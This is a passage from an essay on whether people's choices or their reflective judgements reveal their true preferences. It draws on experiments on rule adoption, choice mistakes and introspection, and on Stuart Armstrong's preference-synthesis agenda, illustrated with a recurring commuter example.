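In each problem, tickets 26 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes. Savage's **sure-thing principle** requires her to ignore those tickets, so she should take the safe option in both problems or the risky one in both. Allais thought it reasonable to choose, as some people do, the safe option in the first problem, where it guarantees a prize, and the risky one in the second, where nothing is guaranteed.

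Slovic and Tversky (1974) showed people an argument against the choice they had just made. Those who broke the principle read a case for obeying it, and those who obeyed it read Allais's case for breaking it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, note that few people changed their answers. But the 1974 study had only 29 participants, and they were not playing for money.

*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a modern repeat, with 147 people and real prizes, that reached the same conclusion. At first 60 people broke the principle, and 32 of them obeyed it after reading the argument for doing so. But 33 of the 87 who had first obeyed it then broke it, nearly all in the way Allais defended, so total violations went from 60 to 61. Both arguments were persuasive, so an observer who took people's second answers as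 their considered view would often have inferred a different view if those people had been given the other argument.

Nielsen and Rehbeck tried to avoid this by letting people choose the rules for themselves. In their experiment, 110 people, mostly undergraduates, considered six rules of rational choice, such as transitivity, which requires someone who picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C. For each rule, participants decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to make that choice themselves, and the decision could affect their pay. They then chose between gambles that tend to lead people to break the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and a choice they had made, and could drop the rule, change the choice, do both or leave everything as it was.

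About 85 per cent of participants adopted any given rule, but adopting one didn't make people more likely to follow it. Those who had adopted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance. M can therefore be a poor predictor of what a person will do, even when she reports M sincerely.

Participants' choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted in 468 cases. They changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 per cent of these cases, dropped the rule in 13 per cent, and changed nothing in 37 per cent. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the original choices in the first group as mistakes by the participants' own standards, because participants had more information when they revised a choice than when they first made it.

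People might also have changed their choices just to comply with a rule. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. Only about 11 per cent of participants adopted any given opposite. When these participants found that they had broken an opposite rule they had adopted, they changed their choices to fit it in 20 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 35 per cent. A willingness to go along with any rule may therefore explain some of the 47 per cent, but probably not all of it.

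The evidence is weaker for independence, the rule closest to Savage's. In an online version with 500 people, participants who adopted independence and then broke it changed their choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time, the same rate as for the opposite rule. People who did worse on a test of careful thinking were more likely to change their choices than to drop the rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that deeper reflection leads people to accept independence.

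Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They confirmed that people want to follow the rules, but found that people treat violations of only two of the six as mistakes. These two are transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The commuter broke IIA when she drove with the bus running but took the train during the bus strike. Bayle and colleagues suggest that the other rules may be too complicated for people to recognise a violation when they see one. If so, someone who keeps a choice after reflection may not be endorsing it.

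### How the question changes the answer

Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd rules had made the sensible ones look better by comparison. They removed the absurd rules and called the remaining four "choice assistants". They also let people reconsider all their choices, including those that broke no rule, and made it easier to see why someone might want to break a rule.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
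|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Gamble 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Suppose two gambles each pay €30 with a probability of 20 per cent. Gamble 1 also pays €9 with a probability of 42 per cent, and gamble 2 pays €9 with a probability of 38 per cent, so first-order stochastic dominance requires people to choose gamble 1. But if the same draw decides both gambles, there can be an outcome in which gamble 1 pays nothing and gamble 2 pays €30. Someone who chose gamble 1 would then see that she could have won €30, and a person who wants to avoid that regret has a reason to choose gamble 2.

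In this version, between 40 and 83 per cent of the 237 participants adopted each rule at the start. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and making choices that fitted it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the clear cases, 70 per cent were intentional. First-order stochastic dominance was the exception, with roughly equal numbers of each.

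The two experiments used different gambles and different definitions, so their percentages don't measure the same thing. Still, it would be risky to treat a single round of reflection as revealing M. If someone shows the commuter a list headed "warnings you ignored", she will probably say she wants to take warnings more seriously. If he shows her the same mornings as evidence of a steady routine, she may say she is happy with it. To use her answer as evidence about v, he needs to know how much the way he asked influenced it.

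### Whether people know how they choose

Even someone with a settled M may not know what she needs to correct. If the commuter thinks she misjudged the warning, when she actually never thought of the car, she will try to improve the wrong part of her reasoning. In an influential paper, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people are largely unaware of what determines their choices, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made afterwards.

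Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that much of the early work on whether people know how they make choices assumed that everyone weighs all the features of every option. Under that assumption, someone who accurately reported using a shortcut would have seemed mistaken about how she chose. In the 2025 studies, only 40 per cent of participants behaved as the assumption requires.

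Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, described by nine features such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. The researchers fitted models to each person's choices and compared the results with the reports. The correlation between reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films. Leaving out people who had used only one feature, and so had an easy task, lowered these figures only slightly.

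Morris and colleagues tested whether people could report accurately on how they chose just by inferring it from their choices, as anyone else could. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The people who made the choices gave more accurate reports than the observers, which suggests that they had some direct knowledge of how they chose.

Reports about shortcuts were less accurate. People who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who had not. The onlooker at the station mainly needs this kind of report, because he wants to know whether the commuter thought of the car.

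A rough calculation suggests that asking her helps, but not much. In Record A, she takes the train after a warning. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that she did or didn't think of the car. After seeing her choice, he puts the probability that she overlooked the car at 0.76, and his mean for v is 0.42. She then tells him that the car never crossed her mind. If she is twice as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 0.87 and his mean for v to 0.45. If her report were perfectly reliable, his mean would be 0.5. The factor of two comes from choices of films and homes, and she might know more or less about what she considers in the morning.

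Participants in these studies also chose from tables that listed every relevant feature, and they reported on their choices minutes later. A woman can know how much weight she gave to comfort without knowing whether she gave it too much.

### Judgements about reasoning as data

Armstrong's later work starts from the passing judgements that people constantly make about rationality, such as "he's being silly" or "I can't think straight when I'm around them". Armstrong calls these thoughts fragments of the models that people use to understand themselves and one another, and he proposes treating them as data about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake.

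An observer could find these fragments in three ways. He could look for the models directly in the brain, which might distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, as with the poker player who either misjudges her cards or wants her friend to win. He could watch for regret and surprise, which show that events differed from what a person's model predicted. Or he could decide to trust some of what people say in some circumstances. A sober, relaxed person talking privately to a computer is more likely to be truthful about herself than an employee speaking in front of the whole office and afraid for his job.

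The commuter's regret could be especially useful to the observer. If she curses herself on the platform for not driving, that is evidence that she had a reason to drive and failed to act on it. If the delay merely annoys her, she may still think she made the right choice. But the observer has to assume he can tell these reactions apart, and he has to allow for hindsight, since losing a sensible bet can make a person regret it.

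By 2019 Armstrong had turned these ideas into a research agenda for combining a person's preferences into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the plan as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which the AI does most of the inferring, but people have to supply the assumptions, the definitions and the method for combining preferences. *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and incomplete, and includes its meta-preferences in the final utility function. The exercise also suggested there might be a cleaner way to combine the agent's partial preferences.

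An invented example shows how much meta-preferences can matter in such a procedure. On a quiet Sunday the commuter says that driving is worth 0.9 to her. On Monday, after an hour in traffic, she says 0.5. With equal weights the average is 0.7, so a helper will put her on the train on an ordinary morning, when the train is worth 0.8. But she has also said that people shouldn't give much weight to what she says just after a traffic jam. If the helper gives Monday's answer a fifth of the weight of Sunday's, the average becomes (0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) / 1.2 = 0.83, and he will send her by car. She didn't tell him to use a fifth, though, and with a weight of one half he would get 0.77 and choose the train.

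### Meta-preferences that conflict or do harm

People can hold conflicting meta-preferences. The commuter may want to take warnings more seriously and also to worry less about her journey. In the earlier illustration, the first wish moves c two-fifths of the way to 1, and we assume here that the second moves it two-fifths of the way to 0. If c starts at 0.5 and she acts on the first wish and then the second, c goes to 0.7 and then to 0.42. In the opposite order, it goes to 0.3 and then to 0.58. After a warning, she gives the train a 0.61 probability of being punctual in the first case and 0.53 in the second. If v is 0.55, she takes the train in the first case and drives in the second, although she has the same preferences and has reflected on the same two wishes in both.

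Armstrong describes meta-preferences as usually treating the person as an integrated whole, but a person's meta-preferences can still conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants left more than a third of their conflicts unresolved. Some were probably tired of the task, since they seemed to leave more conflicts unresolved towards the end. But a person can also think a rule is right in general and still want to make an exception, and then it isn't clear whether the rule or the exception expresses what she wants.

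A meta-preference may also be a product of the biases it is supposed to correct. For example, a commuter values driving at 0.6 and is proud of deciding for herself rather than following her phone. At c = 0.5 she gives the train a 57 per cent chance of being punctual after a warning, so she drives. Then she reflects, decides she has been too easily alarmed, and lowers c to 0.3. She now gives the train a 67 per cent chance and takes it. The train's real chance is 31 per cent, so under her own reward function her reflection lowers her expected reward by 0.29 on every morning with a warning.

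A helper who respects her meta-preference will let her take the train, and might even switch off the warnings. One who wants to satisfy her reward function will try to change her mind. He could argue that she also wants her beliefs to be accurate, and that this wish matters more than her pride. But she may not agree, and if he overrules her, he is applying his own standard. He may also have left out the value she places on her independence when he set v at 0.6. If she values it at more than 0.29 a morning, she is right to take the train.
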